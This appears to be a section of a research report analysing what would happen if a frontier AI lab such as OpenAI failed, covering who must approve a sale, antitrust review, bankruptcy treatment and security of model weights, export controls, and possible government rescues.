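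In April 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its Microsoft partnership that make the company easier to sell (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider, so Amazon or Google could buy it and offer them on its own cloud. Microsoft's licence to the models is no longer exclusive, but it runs until 2032, and OpenAI must keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. A rival that bought OpenAI would be paying Microsoft for years while Microsoft used the same technology. The published terms give Microsoft no right to block a sale, although the full contract may.

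**Other investors** include SoftBank, with about 13%, and Amazon, with roughly 5%. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the *Financial Times*, says Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July. If so, OpenAI has already received the $35 billion that was conditional in the spring, and its September cash figure includes it. The runway calculation doesn't change, but OpenAI has no more money to collect from that commitment.

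Investors would want different deals. SoftBank needs a high price because it borrowed to build its stake. Microsoft and Amazon could accept a lower price if the deal preserved their cloud business, but neither would want the other to buy the lab. Investors with liquidation preferences might favour a quick sale that repaid them, even if it left staff with little.

**The attorneys general of California and Delaware** oversee the Foundation because its assets belong to a charity. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. The Foundation had to keep its power to appoint directors, decisions on safety and security had to put the mission first, and OpenAI promised to stay in California. A takeover that ended the Foundation's control would break at least the first of these conditions, so the buyer would have to renegotiate them. The attorneys general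 could also go to court if they thought the charity was getting too little for its stake.

These powers are weaker in a crisis. In Chapter 11 a court can approve a sale of assets without a shareholder vote, although the attorneys general could still object. Staff and suppliers can also put pressure on the people who formally decide. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "superstakeholders" when they have large stakes in a lab's future profits, and argues that they got Altman reinstated against the wishes of the nonprofit's board. In a distress sale they would again have a lot to gain from a deal and the power to make rejecting it worse.

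### Who would have to agree to a sale of Anthropic?

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a quite different division of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of shares (Class T) that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no vote on most other shareholder matters. The seven co-founders have a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

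If the usual Delaware rules apply, a merger would need approval from the board, whose majority is chosen by the Trust, and then from shareholders, in a vote the founders could decide alone. Either the board or the founders could normally stop a sale. The trustees would not negotiate it themselves, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

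Google and Amazon would have less say than their investments suggest, because Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Selling more ordinary shares would not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes, so Anthropic could raise emergency money from the stock market without the founders losing control. A rescue investor who wanted control would have to persuade the founders to change the voting structure.

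If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shareholders, which could give the public a decisive say in a disputed sale. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. But founders often leave when a company is in trouble, and Mowshowitz also concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough of them have left.

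### Would competition regulators allow it?

US law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Before completing a large deal, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days. If either agency opens a full investigation, the review often takes about a year.

Under the failing-firm defence, an otherwise illegal merger can go ahead if the target was going to leave the market anyway. Courts rarely accept this defence. The two agencies' 2023 merger guidelines set out three conditions that the companies must prove. Suppose Google tried to buy OpenAI in the weak-sales case, where the cash runs out in October 2028.

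1. The lab can't pay its bills in the near future. Losses and falling sales are not enough. OpenAI would fail this test throughout 2027, because it would still have $57 billion at the end of the year. It might pass in the summer of 2028.
2. The lab can't reorganise successfully under Chapter 11. OpenAI would find this hard to prove. A court could let it reject compute contracts, and by the estimate above it would have roughly broken even in the third quarter of 2026 without research. Google would have to show that customers would leave before a reorganisation could work, and that OpenAI had really tried to settle with its creditors.
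3. The lab has looked in good faith for a buyer that would do less harm to competition, and found none. The agencies treat any offer above liquidation value as reasonable, which means above what the assets would fetch outside the market. If Google offered $150 billion and an Emirati fund offered $50 billion, the fund's offer would probably sink the defence, unless a national-security review had already ruled the fund out.

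In a single-lab closure, Google would almost certainly fail the third condition, because other companies would want at least part of OpenAI. The condition would be easier to meet in a sector-wide closure or a credit crisis, when there might be only one serious bidder. Amazon and Apple might not need the defence at all, since their own models are not among the leaders. Regulators would still ask about Amazon's stake in Anthropic and the cloud capacity it rents to other labs.

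A buyer that does need the failing-firm defense faces a timing problem. A lab that expects a year-long review should sign a deal while it still has more than a year of cash, which here means by the autumn of 2027. But a lab with that much cash isn't failing in the legal sense. If it waits until it is, it may run out of money before the review ends unless the buyer lends it some. A bankruptcy sale is somewhat faster because the initial waiting period is 15 days instead of 30, though the agencies can still extend it.

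The failing-firm argument can stop applying within months, as a British case shows. In April 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally approved Amazon's investment in the food-delivery company Deliveroo. The pandemic had hurt Deliveroo's business, and the CMA believed that only Amazon would provide the money in time to save it. Two months later Deliveroo's finances had recovered and the CMA withdrew that reasoning. It eventually cleared the deal because a 16% stake would not harm competition enough to justify blocking it. Like a frontier lab, Deliveroo was a loss-making company that relied on investors' money, and its legal status as a failing firm depended on how willing investors were to fund it that spring.

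Regulators have been less sure what to do about licence-and-hire deals. After Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the CMA decided that a team of staff together with a licence could count as a business, so it could review the deal. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger in substance, but dropped the matter when member states withdrew their requests for a review after a court ruling. Germany's competition authority agreed that such deals could fall under merger control, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for it to review this one.

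In the United States, the press reported inquiries into all three 2024 deals, but no regulator blocked or reversed any of them. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

A buyer of OpenAI's team could not count on regulators being as lenient as they were with Microsoft over Inflection. Britain let that deal stand because Inflection had few users, and Germany did so because Inflection had little business there. Neither would be true of OpenAI. US filing rules would still not apply to a non-exclusive licence, but the antitrust agencies can challenge a deal that did not have to be reported, even after it closes. By then most of the staff might have moved, and a court might have no independent lab to restore.

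## What would happen to the model weights?

A bankrupt lab would most likely sell its model weights to another technology company, under a judge's supervision and under pressure to get the best price for its creditors. Microsoft could probably keep using OpenAI's existing models no matter who bought them. The risk of theft would be greatest in the weeks or months before a sale, because weights are files that anyone with access can copy, and the lab would be losing the staff and money it needs to guard them.

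### How a US bankruptcy works

When the lab files for Chapter 11 in a federal bankruptcy court, an automatic stay bars creditors from suing it, collecting old debts or seizing its property. The stay does not stop government agencies from enforcing safety rules and similar laws. The lab's managers usually remain in charge, but they need the judge's approval for anything outside ordinary business, and a committee of creditors can object.

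If the lab filed for bankruptcy, its weights would become part of the estate, the property available to pay creditors. Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes nearly everything the lab owned or had a legal right to when it filed. Filing gives the lab no new rights, so if it had only a limited right to use some data or software, the estate would have the same limited right.

Section 363 lets the lab sell property "free and clear" of old claims. If it owes $100 billion and sells its weights, code and brand for $60 billion, the creditors share the $60 billion and cannot pursue the buyer for the rest. The lab normally agrees a deal with one bidder, whose offer sets a minimum price, and then holds an auction. The process often takes two or three months, but in September 2008 a judge approved the sale of Lehman Brothers' North American business to Barclays five days after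 Lehman filed. A lab whose customers were leaving could argue for a similarly fast sale.

Section 365 covers executory contracts, under which both sides still have important duties to perform. The lab can keep such a contract if it pays what it already owes and shows that it can meet its future obligations, as the law firm Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) explains. It can also reject the contract, as it might an unwanted compute deal, or in many cases transfer it to a buyer.

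In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee replaces the managers, usually closes the business and sells what is left. The trustee can run the business for a short time with the court's permission, but would need money and staff. A lab would almost certainly try Chapter 11 first, since its products are worth far more while they are running. If nobody would lend the lab money to operate during the case, the judge could convert the case to Chapter 7.

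The collapse of Builder.ai, a London start-up that claimed to build apps largely with AI, settled little about what happens to AI models in bankruptcy. A lender seized $37 million from its accounts in May 2025, and a Chapter 7 case began in Delaware the next month. The case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims for the technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), so the court had little reason to decide who owns a model or how a company can transfer one.

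### In what sense are weights property?

The law protects model weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who steals it, but not a rival who develops something similar independently. A company in distress may cut its security staff, which makes theft easier and weakens its claim to have taken reasonable steps.

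Copyright protection for the weights is more doubtful. Copyright covers the training code that the lab's programmers wrote, but an automated process set the weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court ruled that a work must have a human author to be registered for copyright. That case concerned a picture made by a machine, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to weights.

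Copyright owners may also have claims over the material the lab trained on, and European courts have reached opposite conclusions about such claims. In November 2025, an English judge ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

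A sale in bankruptcy would not remove this risk for the buyer. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) explains that a "free and clear" order can protect the buyer from claims about what the lab did, but not about what the buyer does with the model afterwards. Bidders would probably offer less to allow for future lawsuits.

### Licences the lab might lose

A lab in Chapter 11 can often transfer a contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids the transfer. Non-exclusive patent and copyright licences are an exception, because the owner normally has a right to choose who uses its property. If a lab had licensed an archive from a newspaper, for example, a buyer of the lab would probably need the newspaper's consent to use it.

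Courts disagree about whether the lab could even keep such a licence for itself. Morgan Lewis lists three tests.

| Test | Can the lab keep a licence it could not transfer? | Where courts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | No, even if it has no plan to transfer it | Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits |
| Actual | Yes, unless it really intends to transfer it | First and Fifth Circuits |
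| *Footstar* | Yes if its own managers are in charge, no if a trustee is | Bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York |

Courts that use the hypothetical test read section 365(c) literally. Under that section, a debtor may not "assume or assign" such a contract without consent, so these courts bar the debtor from doing either without consent. Courts that use the actual test consider this unfair to a company that only wants to carry on as before.

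OpenAI is a Delaware company headquartered in California, and courts in both states use the hypothetical test. Large companies can often file for bankruptcy elsewhere if a subsidiary has a connection there, so OpenAI might choose New York or Texas if it depended on licences whose owners were likely to refuse consent.

Licensing restrictions matter less to a frontier lab than to most AI companies, because a lab doesn't need a licence to sell weights it made itself. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, covers companies that adapt another company's model or pay for access to one, and deliberately excludes those that develop and run their own. A buyer of a frontier lab's weights would still need software and data to train the next model. Spencer Fane also notes that courts have not decided whether a model becomes unusable if its maker loses the licence to the training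 data.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025. These rights include model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, and to models meant only for research or internal use, end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence.

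OpenAI and Microsoft did not list the weights separately when they announced the April 2026 changes, so it is an inference that the now non-exclusive licence still covers them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May that Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but does not control OpenAI (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

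Nadella has long seen these rights as protection against OpenAI's failure. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", according to Windows Central. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel after the October 2025 deal, he said Microsoft would use OpenAI's models for the next seven years and train them further.

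Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would probably let Microsoft keep these rights. Congress added it in 1988, after an appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a licence that another business depended on. If a bankrupt licensor rejects the contract, the licensee can either treat the licence as ended and claim damages, or keep using the technology until the licence would have expired.

To see how this would work, suppose OpenAI filed for bankruptcy in October 2028, the weak-sales date, and rejected its agreement with Microsoft.

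1. A court would first ask whether the agreement was executory, because section 365(n) applies only to executory licences, as the law firm Fish & Richardson explains. The agreement probably would be, since both companies have continuing duties. If it were not, OpenAI could not reject it at all. Skadden (2010) describes a Delaware case that suggested a licence might not be executory if the licensor can never terminate it.
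2. The court would then ask whether the licence covered intellectual property as the Code defines it. The definition includes trade secrets, so Baker Donelson thinks a licence to secret weights would probably qualify. It leaves out trademarks, so any right Microsoft had to use the ChatGPT name would depend on other law.
3. Microsoft would have to keep paying any royalties due under the licence. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue in April 2026, so it might owe nothing, unless unpublished terms require other payments.
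4. Microsoft could use the models covered by its licence as they stood on the filing date. It would have no right to later technology, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*, and could not make OpenAI provide maintenance or upgrades, as FindLaw's *Protecting Your Intellectual Property License in Bankruptcy* explains. If OpenAI were halfway through training a model, the two companies could end up in court over the partly trained version.

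Baker Donelson adds that these rights generally survive a sale under section 363. Microsoft would still be wise to raise them before the sale, because in 2003 an appeals court ruled that a tenant who had not objected lost a similar protection when a bankrupt landlord sold its property.

Microsoft's licence would lower the price of OpenAI's weights, because the buyer would have to compete with a company offering the same models. But bankruptcy could free the buyer from the revenue share that OpenAI owes Microsoft. If OpenAI rejected its agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would keep its licence but would probably have to join the other creditors to claim the lost payments.

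The licence also limits OpenAI's control over who uses its models. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was in advanced talks to buy about $500 million more of Microsoft's cloud services, mainly to use OpenAI's models. A company that bought OpenAI would face the same limit.

### Where the weights could go

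| Outcome | Who decides | Who could object | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps operating | Managers, with the judge's approval | Creditors and regulators | Yes, the lab could sell the weights later |
| Takeover before bankruptcy | Board and shareholders | Competition and charity regulators | A court could order a break-up, but the buyer might keep copies |
| Auction in bankruptcy | Managers or a trustee, with the judge's approval | Creditors, licence holders and regulators | Rarely, once a good-faith buyer has paid |
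| Sale to a foreign bidder | As above, and the US president can block it | National-security agencies | The government could force a resale, but not be sure of recovering every copy |
| Deletion | The board before filing, the judge afterwards | Creditors, and opponents in lawsuits who need the weights as evidence | Only if another copy exists |
| Public release | The board before filing, the judge afterwards | Creditors and the government | No |

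An auction could leave several companies with copies of the weights, though a buyer might want sole ownership. If one company offered $30 billion for exclusive rights and three others offered $15 billion each for a copy, creditors would prefer the three sales, which would raise $45 billion. Three organisations would then have to guard the weights instead of one.

Secured creditors could also bid, using the debt they are owed instead of cash. A supplier owed $20 billion, with the weights as collateral, could bid up to $20 billion this way, which might deter other bidders.

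The nearest evidence on how bankrupt companies sell technology comes from patents. *Bankrupt Innovative Firms* (Song Ma, Joy Tong and Wei Wang, 2022) covers about three decades of Chapter 11 cases involving US public companies and uses patent sale records to compare the patents each company sold with those it kept. An earlier version of the paper reported that roughly 40% of the companies sold patents during bankruptcy, mostly in the first two quarters.

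The companies tended to sell patents that were central to their technology rather than peripheral ones. This pattern came almost entirely from companies with a lot of secured debt, and the researchers attributed it to lenders using their rights over patents pledged as collateral. A lab that borrowed against its weights might therefore lose control of them early, even if keeping them gave it the best chance of recovery. In March 2026, OpenAI had no lenders with this power.

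Patents are only a rough guide to weights, however. A patent is public and lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years, so the owner can wait for a better price. Weights are secret, can be copied and soon go out of date. The sample also contained no company like a frontier lab.

**Deletion** would be hard after a filing, because creditors would object to destroying something they could sell. Regulators can sometimes require deletion, as in 2021, when the FTC made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. A board worried about misuse could delete its weights before filing, but creditors could sue the directors. In OpenAI's case, Microsoft might also still have copies of the models.

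Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise would be weakest in a liquidation, because the trustee would have little reason to pay to store an old model that nobody wanted to buy.

**Public release** would also need the creditors' support in practice, since a valuable model would sell for much less once anyone could download it. A donor could buy the weights and release them. The 3D-graphics program Blender became open source this way in 2002, after the company behind it shut down. Its investors agreed to release the code for €100,000, which supporters raised in seven weeks. This could work for an old model with few bidders, but probably not for a lab's best one.

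### Foreign buyers and export controls

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national-security risks. It normally has up to 90 days, and the president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. The government can also force the buyer to sell after a deal closes, as in 2019, when it made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr.

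A bankruptcy sale is subject to the same review. In December 2012 the Chinese car-parts company Wanxiang bid about $257 million and won an auction for most of A123 Systems, a battery maker that had received federal money. An American company bought the military business for about $2 million, and the committee cleared Wanxiang's purchase in January. A frontier lab would be harder to divide, because the same model might both help customers write emails and find security flaws in their rivals' software.

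A foreign bidder could also ask to license a copy of the weights without buying the company. The committee might have no power over a licence alone, so the government would probably have to use export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology. A January 2025 rule covered some model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

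The administration showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly without a published rule. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

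Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It said the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. On June 26 the department allowed some trusted organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos again. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

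The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

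Sending the weights to a foreign buyer would fit the usual meaning of "export" much better than letting a foreigner use a chatbot. So the government would have a stronger case for blocking the sale than it had for restricting Fable and Mythos. It could act before the committee finished its review, and the automatic stay would probably not stop it from doing so.

Domestic bidders would also worry about an order like this. If the government stopped all of OpenAI's sales for 18 days, the company would lose about $2 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. Bidders also might not know what would trigger an order. The administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

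An order covering foreign staff could temporarily make the weights less safe. If some of the engineers guarding them were not American, the lab would have to remove their access and find replacements while other staff were leaving.

### Who would guard the weights?

Guarding a model's weights costs far more than storing them. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about four terabytes, which costs around $90 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Someone with a fast enough connection could copy it in less than an hour. A team of 40 security specialists to guard it, at $500,000 a year each, would cost about $1.7 million a month.

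A lab in bankruptcy would have to keep paying its security team and the cloud companies that host the weights. The automatic stay stops a cloud company from closing an account to collect a debt from before the bankruptcy filing, but does not require it to provide new services without payment. Lenders funding the case would approve the budget and might try to cut security spending, although a leak would destroy much of the value of what they hoped to sell.

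Staff cuts could put the weights at greater risk of theft than missed bills would. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, including through employees. A lab can lower the risk by limiting who has access and watching how they use it. Both become harder when experienced staff resign, managers hand their accounts to others, and bidders ask to inspect the technology. The lab could let bidders test a model without giving them the weights, but bidders might want to examine these before paying billions of dollars.

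Existing law gives some protection. A company in Chapter 11 must still obey valid state laws, as the US Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* explains, and a lack of money does not exempt it. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judicial Code 959(b) and the Stay Part II* describes a case in which a district court ruled that a bankrupt company in Maine had to meet the requirements for an air-pollution licence even though it could not afford to.

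The relevant state law for a frontier lab could be California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a month's pay for the security team in the example. The duty to follow state law is also less certain in Chapter 7, because it applies to a trustee who manages or operates property, and courts may decide that a trustee who is only selling assets does neither.

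A trustee can normally abandon property that is worthless or costs too much to keep. In 1986 the Supreme Court made an exception for a site contaminated with toxic oil, because abandoning it would have broken state laws that protected the public from a known hazard. A court might extend this reasoning to dangerous model weights, but it would need a law that clearly identified the danger.

The Bankruptcy Code does not require a lab to set aside money in advance to guard its weights if it fails. Owners of US nuclear power plants, by contrast, must provide funds for closing them safely. The Code also does not require the court to appoint an independent custodian for the weights. A judge could still order the lab to keep a security budget, limit bidders' access or make the buyer accept security conditions, but someone would have to ask for this and explain why it was worth the cost to creditors.

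Judges have some freedom to choose a lower bid, since they look for the "highest or otherwise best" offer. They usually do so when the lower bidder is more likely to complete the deal. A judge might also consider security concerns, especially if the government objected to a bidder, but creditors would resist giving up much money for them. It is also uncertain whether the lab's safety promises would bind the buyer.

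### Customers and their data

The lab could sell its users' conversations along with its models. If the sale would break the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, who can advise the judge on the sale but cannot veto it. OpenAI's privacy policy has allowed it to transfer personal data in a bankruptcy, so a sale might not break the policy. Privacy laws in California and Europe could still restrict how the buyer used the data.

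The genetic-testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025. The FTC and state attorneys general intervened over its plan to sell millions of customers' data. The court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit connected to the company's founder. The drug company Regeneron had offered $256 million. Because the nonprofit had the stronger claim to continuity and also bid the most, the judge did not have to weigh customers' privacy against a higher offer.

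The lab's internal messages and research records could also be worth a lot to a buyer. Spencer Fane points out that other AI developers might want them as training data, but they may contain legal advice and other companies' secrets. They could also reveal how the lab trained its models, so if a court restricted access only to the weights, a buyer could still learn valuable methods from old emails.

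Business customers would have less protection than Microsoft. Most pay for access to models on the lab's machines and have no copy of the weights. Baker Donelson warns that section 365(n) may not cover this kind of access, so if the lab stopped providing it, customers might have only a claim for damages. Some companies arrange escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of software and releases it if the supplier fails, but a customer would also need enough chips to run a frontier model. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud would be safer, since Microsoft could probably keep serving existing models under its own licence.

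## Would a government step in?

The US government would probably not spend tens of billions of dollars to save one failing lab while its rivals were healthy, and most ways of doing so would require Congress to act. Officials could more easily help arrange a sale, or sign a contract with whoever bought the lab out of bankruptcy. A large rescue is more plausible if the whole sector or the wider economy is in trouble. A foreign government might offer money sooner than the US would, since Emirati state-backed investors were already among OpenAI's most likely backers in autumn 2026. However, the US government could block a deal that gave foreign investors control.

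### The "backstop" episode

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance data-centre chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, quotes the exchange in a letter to Altman (Warren, 2026). Friar also implied that talks with officials had already begun, according to Storyboard18.

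She retracted the remark that night. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, and said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout* reports that she said she had meant that American strength in technology required both the private sector and the government to play their part.

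The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and "If one fails, others will take its place." He thought the government should help with permits and power supply instead. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI should fail if it got into trouble it couldn't fix. On November 7 unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

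OpenAI had suggested something similar in a letter to the White House on October 27, nine days before Friar spoke. It proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including production of the grid equipment that data centres need. It also wanted Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Altman's statement doesn't strictly contradict the letter, because he rejected only guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, not aid for the industry. But as Warren pointed out, OpenAI would gain a lot from industry-wide aid.

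Warren first wrote to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on November 18, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She asked whether officials had met AI companies about a backstop or prepared "an explicit or implicit" one, and wanted answers by December 1. Sacks had not replied by January 28, when she wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's revenue forecasts, its spending commitments for the next year and a list of its talks with the government about guarantees, all by February 13. No public reply from OpenAI is known.

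### The US position in late 2026

In 2026 the debate in Washington moved from guarantees to ownership. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) summarises reporting that Altman had suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a much more drastic version. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, vote them and appoint directors. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund's income would pay for dividends to the public, housing and other needs.

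Three days later Trump said that a public stake in the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Supporters in the industry had much smaller stakes in mind, between 1% and 5% (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). The government might take similar stakes in other developers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Altman said he wanted Americans to share in the gains from AI. Mallaby noted in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that Altman might also want government contracts or Trump's goodwill.

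Giving the government shares would not rescue a lab, because the lab would receive no cash. If OpenAI sold the government 5% at its November valuation, it would raise $62.5 billion, enough for about 17 months at its 2026 burn rate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, called a public stake in companies that lose this much "a bailout in a blazer", which describes a purchase much better than a gift.

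Trump was still interested in federal stakes on December 1, when he was considering one in Nvidia despite a warning from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Charles, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*). The administration is not known to have withdrawn its promise of no bailout. But Sacks, who made the promise in a post on X, had left the job by June, and such a post does not bind the government.

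After the Democrats' midterm victories, a president who wanted new money for a lab would need Democratic votes, and the party is under pressure to refuse. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), published on November 20, the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry "under any circumstance".

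Politics could change again before OpenAI needed help, and today's promises would mean little by then. In the weak-sales case, OpenAI runs out of cash in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election. On its own forecasts, it runs out in May 2029, four months into the next president's term.

### What could the government do?

| Tool | Legal basis | Who pays | Would it need Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
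| Loan guarantee | A lending programme created by law | Taxpayers, if the lab defaults | Yes, for a lab's general costs |
| Share purchase | A spending law that allows it | Taxpayers, who also share any gains | Yes, for a sum this large |
| Government contract | Ordinary purchasing law | The agency that buys the service | Not within its existing budget |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law on supplies for national defence | Taxpayers, and customers whose orders the government delays | Yes, for large sums |
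| Arranged private sale | No special power needed | The buyer | No, unless the government adds money |
| Full public ownership | A specific act of Congress | Taxpayers | Yes |

With a **loan guarantee**, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Since 1990, agencies have needed money from Congress to cover the expected loss before guaranteeing a loan. Suppose the government guaranteed $100 billion of OpenAI's debt, thought default 40% likely and expected to recover half the money after a default. The expected loss would be $20 billion, and Congress would have to provide about that much, less any fees. Some existing programmes help indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. Such a loan can help supply a data centre with electricity, but it can't cover a lab's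 staff or rent.

**Buying shares** would give the lab money it doesn't have to repay. In the best-known example, the government took 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, according to EnkiAI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. Congress had already set that money aside for chip-making. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the administration has often taken shares in return for federal money that companies were originally meant to receive without giving up ownership. By June 2026 the government held stakes in about 20 companies, by the Cato Institute's count. This would be hard to repeat for a lab, because no existing fund for AI developers is nearly large enough. Intel's $8.9 billion would cover OpenAI's cash burn for a little over two months.

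An agency with the budget can give a lab a **contract** without a new law. It normally has to invite competing bids, but it can choose one supplier to keep that supplier available for a national emergency. In 2025, OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, enough to cover less than two days of its current cash burn. At its 2025 gross margin of 43%, OpenAI would need about $170 billion a year in extra government sales to cover the $73 billion burn in the weak-sales case, which is more than the federal government spends on information technology in a year.

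The Defense Production Act gives the government two powers that could help a lab. The government can require companies to put its orders first, so it could make a cloud provider keep serving a lab that was doing defence work, although someone would still have to pay the provider. It can also use purchases, loans and guarantees to expand production that the country needs for defence. According to Warren's 2025 letter, OpenAI asked the administration to use the act for guarantees or grants to support its data centres. But officials can't use the act's guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy unless the president certifies to Congress that the bankruptcy would seriously harm defence production. The fund behind these powers has usually received about a billion dollars or less at a time, and most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it.

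An arranged sale is the cheapest option. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund, and 14 of them put $3.6 billion of their own money into it. Officials could do the same with a lab's suppliers and rivals. They could also promise a quick merger review, though states and competitors could still sue. This works only if the buyers have money, so it is best suited to cases where only one lab is closing.

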